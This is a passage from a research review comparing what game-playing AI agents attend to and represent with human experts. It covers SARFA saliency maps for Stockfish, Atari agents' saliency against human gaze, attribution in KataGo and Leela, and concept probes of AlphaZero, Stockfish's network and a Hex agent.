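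The agent in this comparison was Stockfish 10, which combined hand-written evaluation rules with search. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* that they had set out to understand AlphaZero. But they used neural agents for chess and Go only as illustrations and did not compare them against the experts' marks, so the figure of 0.92 is not evidence about what a self-taught network has learned.

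The puzzles also make agreement likely. If a knight guards the only square from which White can win, removing it ruins the move, and any program that searches deeply enough will show this. An expert who understands the solution will mark the same knight. Stockfish and the expert could pick it in quite different ways, Stockfish by checking millions of positions and the expert by recognising a familiar pattern.

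### Maps as hints

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. Forty players rated 1600 to 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
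| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Forty players and 15 puzzles make 600 attempts, or about 150 per condition if divided evenly. A gain of nearly 16 percentage points over no map is probably not due to chance, though attempts by the same player are not independent. The older maps made players worse overall. By Puri and colleagues' own figures, players with the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer, although the paper describes those maps as marginally better than none.

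Because the engine's move was the solution, the map explaining it worked as a hint. A good hint points to the pieces involved in the solution, whether or not the engine's choice depended on them. A chess coach could draw an equally useful map without running Stockfish. The study therefore shows that SARFA's maps help club players, but it doesn't test whether the maps describe the engine correctly.

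### When human agreement chooses the formula

Stockfish was the same program under all three formulas. The older maps alone might suggest that it gives weight to pieces human experts ignore, while SARFA's maps show that its important pieces are largely the ones experts choose. A claim that an engine attends to the same pieces as a master is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the formula.

Much of the case for SARFA is that it agrees with people. If a formula is chosen because it agrees with experts, that agreement can't prove that the engine resembles them. A formula that made Stockfish look unlike the experts would have scored worse, even if it had described Stockfish more accurately.

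Huber, Limmer and André (2021) raised this objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, pointing out that the experts' marks test whether a map matches human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent's. Researchers who study explanations of language models make the same distinction. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a useful check must also be able to refute the explanation. Comparing a map with experts' marks can refute the claim that the map looks human, but not the claim that it describes Stockfish.

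SARFA's score of 0.92 is unlikely to come from overfitting, because the method has no parameters fitted to the marks and only a handful of variants competed. Puri and colleagues also gave a reason for specificity that doesn't depend on the dataset, which is that a piece that affects all moves equally can't explain why the agent preferred one of them. That argument seems right when the question is why the agent chose one move over another. But their examples rely on a human reading of the position to establish that the queen is "not involved in the tactic", and that reading is part of what a comparison with experts is supposed to test.

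Researchers can instead choose the formula with a test that involves no human judges. Huber and colleagues started with a fully obscured Atari screen and uncovered pixels from the highest saliency score to the lowest. If the scores are faithful, the agent's original preference should return quickly. With the screen obscured in black, SARFA was best in three of four games at finding what mattered to the choice of action, but simpler masking methods were better at finding what mattered to the agent's estimate of its prospects. With random pixels instead of black, SARFA did poorly on its original settings. It recovered in some games, but only after the researchers also changed how it altered the screen.

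Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, compared methods for ranking pieces by importance in Breakthrough, a board game in which the first player to reach the far row wins. He deleted the piece each method ranked highest and let an agent similar to AlphaZero play on against itself. In the positions that looked most favourable for the player to move, that player normally won 90% of games. This fell to 50% when the deleted piece was chosen by a simple method that tests the effect of removing each piece in turn, about as large a drop as any method achieved. In another test, however, the same method was the worst at identifying the piece that would go on to win the game. The best method therefore depends on what the researcher wants it to find, even when no human judges are involved.

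### Attribution for neural engines

Researchers have since applied attribution to neural chess and Go engines, mostly without a set of expert marks like the one for Stockfish. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to imitate the policy of a Leela-type model, rather than removing pieces from the board and testing a finished network. They also trained a second network to hide as much of the board as it could. The first network receives no information about hidden pieces, so the map of what was hidden is guaranteed to show what information was available to it.

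Hidden pieces can still matter. In one checkmate puzzle, the black king received a low score even though the puzzle was about attacking it. Its score rose when the researchers moved it to a less usual square. They suggest that the network had learned to infer a castled king's position from the pieces around it. An expert who marked the king as important would seem to disagree with the network, even though the network may have accounted for the king without needing its square as input. The guarantee also applies only to the imitating network, which may have learned to use the board differently from the original.

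*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) scores groups of stones, because a move in Go can depend on the shape several stones make. It studies the value network of KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. To measure the effect of having two stones together, the researchers took the network's estimate with both present, subtracted the two estimates with only one present, and added back the estimate with neither. The same idea extends to larger groups, but *n* stones give 2ⁿ possible boards, so they limited each analysis to ten stones.

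Professional players helped choose 50 groups of stones and interpret the results. Some results agreed with ordinary Go knowledge, such as a low score for a white stone that the players considered a wasted move. Other results confused the players. In one position, a group of three stones scored +1.00, favouring White, while another group that shared two of those stones scored −1.15, favouring Black. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023), which also analyses KataGo, observes that patterns in a program stronger than people need not reflect human understanding.

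These confusing groups might be new Go knowledge, or they might come from the calculation. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but many of the altered boards do not. Zhou and colleagues found that the network's estimates level off on these lopsided boards, which made the extracted patterns look more complicated. They corrected for this and added an optional penalty on large groups, which together produced simpler patterns. The patterns the professionals saw therefore depended partly on a preference for explanations that people can learn.

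For chess, Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, measured each piece's contribution to an engine's evaluation. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine starting with only the two kings and adding the other pieces in random order. A piece's score is the average change in White's winning chances when it arrives:

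*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *f* is the estimated probability that White wins, *n* is the number of pieces other than kings, and the sum covers every set *S* of those pieces that leaves out piece *i*. If two knights do the same job, each now gets half the credit instead of none. In one of Spinnato's examples, a free white rook contributed 0.56 to White's chances and a trapped black rook only 0.32 to Black's.

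These averages give boards with few pieces as much weight as nearly full ones. As Spinnato warns, a piece's score therefore doesn't measure how much the evaluation would change if that piece were removed from the actual position. The score also explains the evaluation rather than the choice of move, so a queen can score highly even if the best move has nothing to do with it.

Spinnato also applied the method to Stockfish and Leela in a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines rated White's position as better, but Stockfish gave much more weight to White's rook on f6 than to Black's queen on h8, while Leela gave them similar weight. The difference can't come from a change of formula, because the same one was used for both. One position is little evidence about the engines in general, but if the difference held up across many positions, it would mean that superhuman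 engines give different weights to the same pieces, and a master's marks could not match them all equally well.

The human side of the comparison also varies between studies. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose chess ideas that might explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. An idea scored well if it held in new positions that followed from the better move and failed in positions where the advantage was gone. They say this score does not measure whether the idea reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

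Fifteen titled players then chose between two explanations at a time without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%). When two of these players judged the same pair, they made the same choice only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tactical puzzles with one correct move probably produce more agreement than these quieter positions, in which the better move kept only a modest advantage. SARFA's close match with the experts' marks may therefore not carry over to ordinary positions, where experts may disagree about what matters.

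## Human gaze and agents' saliency maps in Atari games

Puri and colleagues compared the pieces important to Stockfish's play with pieces that experts had marked by hand. For Atari games, researchers can use recorded eye movements instead. In the most direct comparison, Guo and colleagues compared people's gaze with the saliency maps of agents that had learned the same games.

### Gaze recorded one frame at a time

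An Atari game normally runs at 60 frames a second, but a player takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. Zhang and colleagues point out that a recording made at full speed therefore pairs many actions with the wrong frame. In their example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the player moved the paddle left 17 frames after the move was needed and lost a life.

In Atari-HEAD, the game pauses at every frame, which removes this delay from the data and gives the player time to look around. In a simple frame of Frostbite, one player made a single fixation and decided in 217 milliseconds. A more complicated frame took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. Players could also hold down a key to run the game at 20 frames a second. The dataset contains 117 hours of play and 328 million gaze samples. The eye tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of visual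 angle, less than 1% of the width of the screen.

Guo and colleagues couldn't use these recordings alone. Their agents often got into trouble that good players avoid, so the dataset has no gaze for many of the frames the agents saw. They therefore trained a network to predict a heat map of where a player would probably look, given four consecutive frames. They used about 80% of the trials for training and the rest for testing. They kept each trial whole, because neighbouring frames are so alike that splitting a trial would have put near-copies of the training frames into the test set.

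The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Guo and colleagues made the agents' saliency maps by blurring small patches of the screen, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. For each of six games, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and made a saliency map and a predicted human gaze map for each frame. Five agents trained from different random starting points had very similar saliency maps, with an average correlation of 0.924, so the researchers averaged their maps.

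### Two measures of overlap

Each map assigns a number to every point on the screen, and the numbers in a map add up to one. If *P* is the agent's map and *Q* is the human map, their correlation is

CC = cov(*P*, *Q*) / (*σ*ₚ *σ*_Q)

where cov is the covariance and *σ* the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no linear relation. It counts two kinds of disagreement equally: the agent may respond to something people don't look at, or fail to respond to something they do.

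Guo and colleagues did not want to treat these two cases alike, because people can keep track of an object without looking at it. They added a second measure, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that SARFA also uses:

KL = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ log(*ε* + *Q*ᵢ / (*ε* + *P*ᵢ))

The sum runs over all points on the screen, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each term is multiplied by *Q*ᵢ, so points where nobody looks contribute nothing. A low divergence means the agent responds to the places people look at.

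A simplified Breakout screen might have four areas, containing the ball, the paddle, the score and the bricks. In the first case, a person looks only at the ball, while the agent responds equally to the ball and the score. In the second, the person looks equally at the ball and the paddle, while the agent responds only to the ball. The correlation is 0.58 in both cases, but the divergence is 0.69 in the first, where the agent responds to something extra, and 17.3 in the second, where it misses the paddle. Responding to the score still raises the divergence slightly because the agent's map must add up to one, which leaves less for the ball.

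### More skill, more overlap

Averaged over the six games, the agents' correlation with predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. More than half of the final correlation was present before training because untrained networks already respond to visually striking objects, which people also tend to look at.

The agents never received any gaze data, yet their correlation with human gaze, 0.320, was more than half that of a network trained to predict gaze. That network was trained on the same players' eye movements, but its correlation with their recorded gaze on the test trials was only 0.562. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic standard, since which of several approaching enemies a player checks first is probably partly a matter of chance.

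The two figures are only roughly comparable. The 0.562 comes from comparing predicted gaze with recorded gaze during human play, and the 0.320 from comparing agents' maps with predicted gaze during the agents' play. Predicted maps are usually smoother than recorded ones, so the agents' maps might match real gaze less well. A better standard would be how closely one player's gaze matches another's on the same frame, but this is hard to measure because each player's game unfolds differently.

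The agents' saliency maps also became more similar to human gaze as their scores rose. Guo and colleagues measured similarity and score at ten stages of training and found an average correlation of 0.813 across the five games in which the agents scored any points. When they replaced human gaze with a map of movement on the screen, the average correlation was 0.404, and with a map of striking visual features it was −0.258. Overall, the agents did not simply become more responsive to whatever moved or stood out. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, however, the correlation for the movement map was nearly as high as for gaze.

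Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other, so the correlation of 0.813 doesn't show that the agents played better because they responded to what people look at. Comparing agents trained by different methods avoids part of this problem. Guo and colleagues examined agents from six other algorithms and again found that those with higher scores had more human-like saliency maps, with an average correlation of 0.631.

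The results differ greatly between games, which the averages don't show. The table gives the correlation between score and similarity to human gaze for each game. The middle column shows how many of the points that people fixated on, in frames from human play, had above-average importance for the agent.

| Game | During training, predicted gaze | During training, recorded fixations | Across algorithms |
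|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that recorded fixations support their main findings. That seems fair for most of the games but not for Frostbite, where the relation turned negative. Neither Frostbite result (−0.46 and 0.30) was statistically significant, so the game provides little evidence of a trend either way.

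### What agents watch and people remember

An agent's saliency map also depends on how much weight its training gives to future rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*ᵗ of its full value, where *γ* is the discount factor. A reward loses half its weight in about seven steps with *γ* = 0.9, in 69 steps with the usual setting of 0.99, and in almost 7,000 steps with 0.9999.

Guo and colleagues trained agents with seven values of *γ*. Overall, the agents' maps were most like human gaze at *γ* = 0.9. In Breakout, agents trained at 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, and those trained at 0.99 responded to both the ball and the display of remaining lives. Those trained at 0.9999 responded mainly to the display, which matters only much later. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited oxygen supply. Agents trained at 0.9 responded to an approaching enemy, as people did, while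 more far-sighted agents also responded to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen.

People rarely look at the oxygen bar in Seaquest, but they can't be ignoring it. The Atari-HEAD players scored far more than the agents did, and they could hardly have done so if they kept running out of oxygen. An occasional glance is enough because the level changes slowly and a person can remember it. The agents see only the last few frames, so they have to read the oxygen level from those. People and agents may therefore both use the oxygen level, even though people rarely look at the bar.

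With *γ* = 0.9, the more short-sighted agents also scored 15% more in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man than agents with the usual *γ*. Guo and colleagues suggest that being a little short-sighted keeps an agent focused on urgent threats. But changing *γ* also changes the agent's objective and how easily it learns, so the higher scores may have had little to do with attention.

### Overlooking a danger or misjudging it

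An agent can lose a life because it overlooks a danger or responds to it in the wrong way. To distinguish these causes, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. They left out Freeway, where the agents hardly made mistakes. If the agent's saliency map was less like human gaze than usual in these frames, the agent had probably missed something. Otherwise, it had probably chosen the wrong action.

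In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored, the maps became less similar to human gaze before the character died. In one frame, the agent responded to the foot of a ladder, while the gaze network predicted that people would watch the character and a nearby enemy. The maps also differed from human gaze in Frostbite, where an agent responded to the entrance of an igloo instead of the character, which an enemy was about to reach.

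In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps became more similar before a death. One agent responded strongly to Ms. Pac-Man and to the ghost beside her, as a person would, but then steered her into the ghost. In Seaquest, an agent responded to an empty oxygen bar but did not refill it in time. Because the blurring method counts any change in the policy, an object can score highly even if it prompts the wrong move.

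The higher similarity in Ms. Pac-Man may have a simpler cause. When a ghost is about to catch her, the two most important objects on the screen are next to each other. Agent and human maps will then overlap more, even if the agent is no better at recognizing the danger. Guo and colleagues suspect that dangerous situations had a similar effect in another of their tests, but say only more controlled experiments could confirm it.

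The gaze predictions are also least certain in these frames, because the network learned from good players, who seldom reach the situations in which the agents die, and its accuracy was measured on human play. Of the six games, gaze was hardest to predict in Montezuma's Revenge, where the correlation between predicted and recorded gaze was 0.447, compared with 0.666 for Ms. Pac-Man. Guo and colleagues treat saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the game, not as proof of why an agent failed.

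The researchers also showed the agents frames from late in the human players' games, with scores higher than any agent had reached. The similarity between human gaze and the agents' saliency maps fell sharply in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these frames contained objects new to the agents. In Frostbite, people looked at a polar bear. In Montezuma's Revenge, they looked at a burning beacon, while the agent responded to a skull it had encountered before. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where familiar objects only became faster and more numerous.

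### The same method for people and agents

Guo and colleagues compared where people looked with what changed the agents' output. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same method for both people and agents. They trained one network to hide most of the screen and another to predict the player's next action from what remained, much as Hammersborg and Strümke did for chess. The visible parts form a map of the features that are enough to predict the player's action. Krauss and Yairi made these maps for the Atari-HEAD players and for trained agents in six games, three of which Guo and colleagues had also used.

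They then measured how well each map matched human gaze, as predicted by a third network that considered about three seconds of eye movements. A random map would score 1. Maps from human play averaged 3.75 and maps from agents' play 3.25. With only six games, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and in Space Invaders the agents' maps matched gaze better than the human ones.

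The maps made from people's own actions therefore matched human gaze only slightly better than the agents' maps did. If this result holds up, much of the mismatch between agents and human gaze may arise because people also attend to things they don't look at directly. In the driving game Enduro, people mostly look at the road far ahead, but the position of their own car also helps to predict what they will do. An agent that responds to its own car would seem unlike a person in a gaze comparison, even though the person probably sees the car from the corner of their eye. Krauss and Yairi caution that the maps can't prove this, because a feature can predict a player's action even if the player didn't attend to it.

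Some of the match with gaze may also reflect a habit of looking at the middle of the screen. A fixed patch in the centre, the same size as the human maps, scored 2.92 on average. In Enduro it scored 5.05, compared with 3.36 for the map made from human play. Without this check, any agent that responds to the middle of the screen can appear to attend to what humans attend to.

People also seem to need less of the screen. As Krauss and Yairi hid more of it, their predictions lost about twice as much accuracy for agents as for people, although the difference varied widely between games. In Freeway, the maps from human play mainly show the chicken while it waits, then the road in front of it as it crosses, whereas the agents' maps cover most of the cars. Guo and colleagues also found that people attend to fewer regions than agents do.

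An agent's average gaze map can also resemble the human one even when the agent looks around the screen differently. The agent in *CR-Eyes* sees only one of 25 screen regions at a time and has to learn both where to look and what to do. It remembers the last four regions it saw and is penalized for large eye movements. Early in a game, the map of everywhere it had looked was close to the human map, but the order and timing of its glances differed from those of humans. In one scene from Asterix, the agent's character was in the top left corner while its gaze stayed on an empty area at the middle right.

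Adding up fixations over a game discards their order, so two players can produce the same map without ever looking at the same thing at the same time. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing maps frame by frame, but their maps still can't show whether an agent anticipates what will happen next, as people often do when they look where they expect something to appear.

### Whether the trend continues above human level

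Most of the agents that Guo and colleagues studied played worse than the human players. A beginner improves at Breakout by learning to follow the ball and the paddle, which competent players already watch, so it makes sense that agents' saliency maps become more like human gaze as their scores approach human scores. An agent could surpass people by, for example, reacting faster, steering more precisely or tracking more objects at once. Faster reactions wouldn't necessarily change which objects matter to the agent, but tracking more objects would make its map less like human gaze.

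In Freeway, the one game these agents nearly mastered, their saliency maps became slightly less similar to human gaze at the end of training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning to respond to the chicken's starting point at the bottom of the screen. The drop was small and the game is very simple, so this is weak evidence that the trend reverses as agents approach mastery.

Krauss and Yairi used stronger agents, whose typical score was about 1.8 on a scale where the standard human score is 1. These agents still may not have beaten the Atari-HEAD players, who could pause the game. In five of the six games, those players' average score was higher than both of the earlier human averages that Zhang and colleagues list. A proper test would follow one agent from below human level to well above it and measure how closely its saliency maps match human gaze throughout.

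### The missing comparison in chess and Go

Chess would suit a comparison of human and agent attention better than Atari, because the best chess programs are far stronger than any person and psychologists have recorded players' gaze for decades. But no published study appears to have compared the gaze of chess or Go players with attribution from a superhuman network. The closest studies each cover only part of this comparison.

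In *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction*, Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict where chess players look. Their gaze data came from 30 players, most of intermediate strength, who tried to find checkmates in 11 positions. The researchers averaged all the players' gaze into one map per position because individual maps had too few fixations for the network to learn from. They then expanded the 11 maps to 6,600 examples by cutting the board into smaller sections, swapping the colours of the pieces and turning the board around.

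For some versions of the network, Le Louedec and colleagues also made artificial gaze maps from about two thousand online games. They assumed that a player looks at the piece about to move, at its destination, more briefly at the squares between, and at the enemy king if the move gives check. On positions left out of training, the versions' average correlations with real gaze ranged from 0.54 to 0.66. They performed about as well as the Atari gaze network, but on a far smaller set of situations and with beginners and experts mixed together. Le Louedec and colleagues were not studying how a chess program chooses moves, so they compared their maps only with human gaze.

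Go researchers have instead compared networks with human concepts. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps from a Go network that correspond to familiar ideas. One map highlights three black stones in danger and a distant black stone they can reach through a sequence of moves, which the researchers interpret as the pattern Go players call a ladder. People judged the match by inspecting a few selected positions, and nobody recorded where a Go player would look.

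Studies of four-in-a-row, a simpler board game, have linked gaze more closely to a strong program. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and try to line up four. van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) used eye movements to check a model of how people choose moves. Huang, Velarde and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-based predictive eye movements support sequential memory encoding*, used a model that had learned from a near-optimal program. They recorded the gaze of 16 people who watched and memorised sequences of moves over six sessions and played the game between the memory tests. As the sessions went on, people looked more at the empty squares where the model predicted the next piece would go, and better players did this more.

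Huang and colleagues mainly compared gaze with the moves a strong player would make, rather than with the pieces those moves depend on. They also estimated how much people looked at pieces relevant to the likely next moves, which is closer to attribution, but they determined relevance using features defined in advance. Chess researchers could run the same kind of analysis with Leela's policy and instead measure each piece's relevance by the effect of removing it. Sheridan and Reingold's paired problems would be a good place to start, because experts' gaze shifts when a knight replaces a bishop, and a network's scores for both boards would be easy to compute.

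## Whether human chess concepts can be read from a network's activations

Eye tracking and attribution identify places on the board, but neither shows how a player or a network interprets the pieces there. A master and a network might both respond to the pawns in front of a king, the master because the king looks exposed and the network for some unrelated reason. Researchers use probes to test whether a network's activations carry information about concepts that chess players have named, such as king safety, mobility and the bishop pair.

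### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. Their rule for the bishop pair gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A mobility rule gives a range of values, depending on how freely each side's pieces can move. A computer can apply these rules to any position, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

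The researcher runs the network on a position and records the activations after one layer. AlphaZero has 256 of them for each square, or 16,384 in all. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*g*(**z**) = **w**ᵀ**z** + *b*

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step converts the sum into a probability. The network stays fixed while the training procedure adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

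(1/*N*) Σₙ (*g*(**z**ₙ) − *c*ₙ)² + *λ*(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|)

where *c*ₙ is the true value of the concept in position *n*. The first part is the average squared error over *N* training positions. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The result is a sparse probe, which relies on only a small share of the activations. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

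McGrath and colleagues deliberately kept the probe simple. A more powerful one could itself learn to compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

They scored each probe on positions it had not seen, using

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose four positions have true values of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −2, 1, −1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so *r*² is 0.75.

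A high score means little without controls. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input, because some concepts, such as the number of pawns, are easy to read directly from the board. In a second control, they replaced the concept's values with random numbers, because a probe that could predict those could fit almost anything.

The raw-input control matters because a network can't add information about a position beyond what is in its input. It can only lose that information or make it easier to extract. A probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is at a given layer, and a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone.

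### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. For most concepts they trained the probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which adds up scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, and repeated this at many stages of its training.

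Stockfish's total score could be read well from AlphaZero's activations after ten layers, with *r*² above 0.75 in every version trained for at least 64,000 of its million steps. Early in training, the score was barely readable. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, gave very similar results. Since AlphaZero learned only from self-play, these results are good evidence that parts of human chess knowledge come from the game itself and not just from human tradition.

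Other concepts showed different patterns across the layers. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move became more accurate all the way to the later layers, which suggests that the network processes some information about the opponent's replies without any search. Some of this rise occurs because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so AlphaZero needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal.

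Stockfish's overall threat score and its material imbalance score, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, were instead easiest to read in an early layer and then became much harder to read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Many of the least readable concepts involved pawns. Probes did poorly, for example, on the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few concepts scored close to zero in every layer. The penalty on weights may be responsible, because a pawn concept often depends on many squares at once and a sparse probe can use only some of them. The low scores therefore may not reflect a real difference between the network and the master whom Chase and Simon tested, whose chunks were full of pawn chains.

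The probes can find only concepts that someone has defined, so McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the third layer tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which a human player might also count before starting an exchange. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. They might represent ideas that people don't have, or known ideas in a form that is hard to recognize.

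### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the roughly 15 positions, out of 30,000, where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

These errors come from a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish looks further ahead while pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that the search will reach anyway. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the hanging queen when it evaluates the unfinished position. The probe apparently detected this in the network's activations.

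A human master would also see at a glance that the queen was about to be captured. So in these positions, AlphaZero differs from the supposedly human concept because Stockfish's formula is a poor substitute for human judgement. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking example. They still expect most errors to be simple failures of the probe.

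### Readable does not mean used

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. If AlphaZero's activations encoded the number of enemy pieces near the king, a probe might predict king safety well even if the network didn't represent king safety more broadly. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this, because the two would usually be correlated there too.

It is often impossible to change the board so that one concept changes and the others don't. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. Moving the queen out of danger would change whether the king is in check, along with much else.

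The sparsity penalty can cause the opposite error and hide a concept that is present. If AlphaZero marked a capturable queen with a high activation on the queen's square, a complete probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often and miss capturable queens elsewhere.

A concept may have no influence on the move even if it can be read perfectly from the activations. To get closer to the network's decisions, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value output from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material began to predict the value after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps handled material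 crudely, the one at 32,000 handled it solidly, and the one at 64,000 handled king safety better.

His judgement suggests that the concepts became readable at about the time they began to affect play. But AlphaZero was improving at almost everything then, including its openings, so we can't tell from the timing alone which concepts caused the better moves.

### Concepts and moves in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used both probes and direct tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other.

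For each of nine concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so the boards held the same information but no longer made sense as Hex. They compared a probe's accuracy on the real and rearranged boards to measure how much the agent's knowledge of Hex contributed.

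The tests of play used boards where the agent would win if it responded correctly to an attack on the pattern and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win, and probes could also read them from its activations.

The agent did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn not to waste moves on these cells, but the agent still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Dead cells were also harder to detect with probes than most other concepts. The agent had little reason to learn this concept, because a wasted move makes no difference if it wins anyway.

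The best layer for reading the same pattern also depended on the rest of the board. The final layers gave the best results when completing a bridge would win at once, and the middle layers did when the bridge would help only later in the game. Lovering and colleagues suggest that information needed for the next move stays close to the output, although patterns that decide the game may also need more layers to recognise because they involve more of the board.

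During training, the agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network then learned to reproduce them. This result connects concepts with behaviour more closely than the chess results do, but Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where its network fails to encode the pattern.

### What Stockfish's network leaves out

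Some versions of Stockfish contain both a hand-written evaluation function and a neural network, so the two can be compared. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used the concepts from the hand-written function to predict the network's evaluations of 100,000 positions. A weighted sum of the concepts explained less than half of the variation in those evaluations.

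King safety was one of the largest differences between the two evaluations. It contributed 0.086 to the *r*² for the hand-written evaluation but 0.019 to the *r*² for the network, and probes found little sign of it in the network's activations. Yet in positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was winning, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network often evaluated attacks on the king better. The hand-written function tended to overestimate the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately.

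A low probe score for "king safety" may therefore reflect the programmers' crude formula rather than a network that doesn't account for the king's safety, and a grandmaster might well prefer the network's assessment. However, Stockfish's network is a weaker test than AlphaZero of whether networks discover human concepts independently, because human heuristics influenced its training.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether the concepts that can be read from a network are the important ones. They trained versions of Stockfish's network, each without positions that contained one particular concept, such as only one player having a pair of bishops. Each version played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. They used the loss in strength as a measure of the concept's importance.

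| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes could detect the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although losing the concept of the bishop pair lowered the program's Elo twice as much. Across all six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in Elo, but with so few concepts, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better guide to the loss in Elo, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network.

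Leaving out positions can also remove other things the network would have learned from them, which is a weakness of this test. The version trained without knight-pair advantages, for example, overvalued the second knight. Even so, the experiment gives a practical reason not to rank a network's concepts by how easily a probe can read them.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

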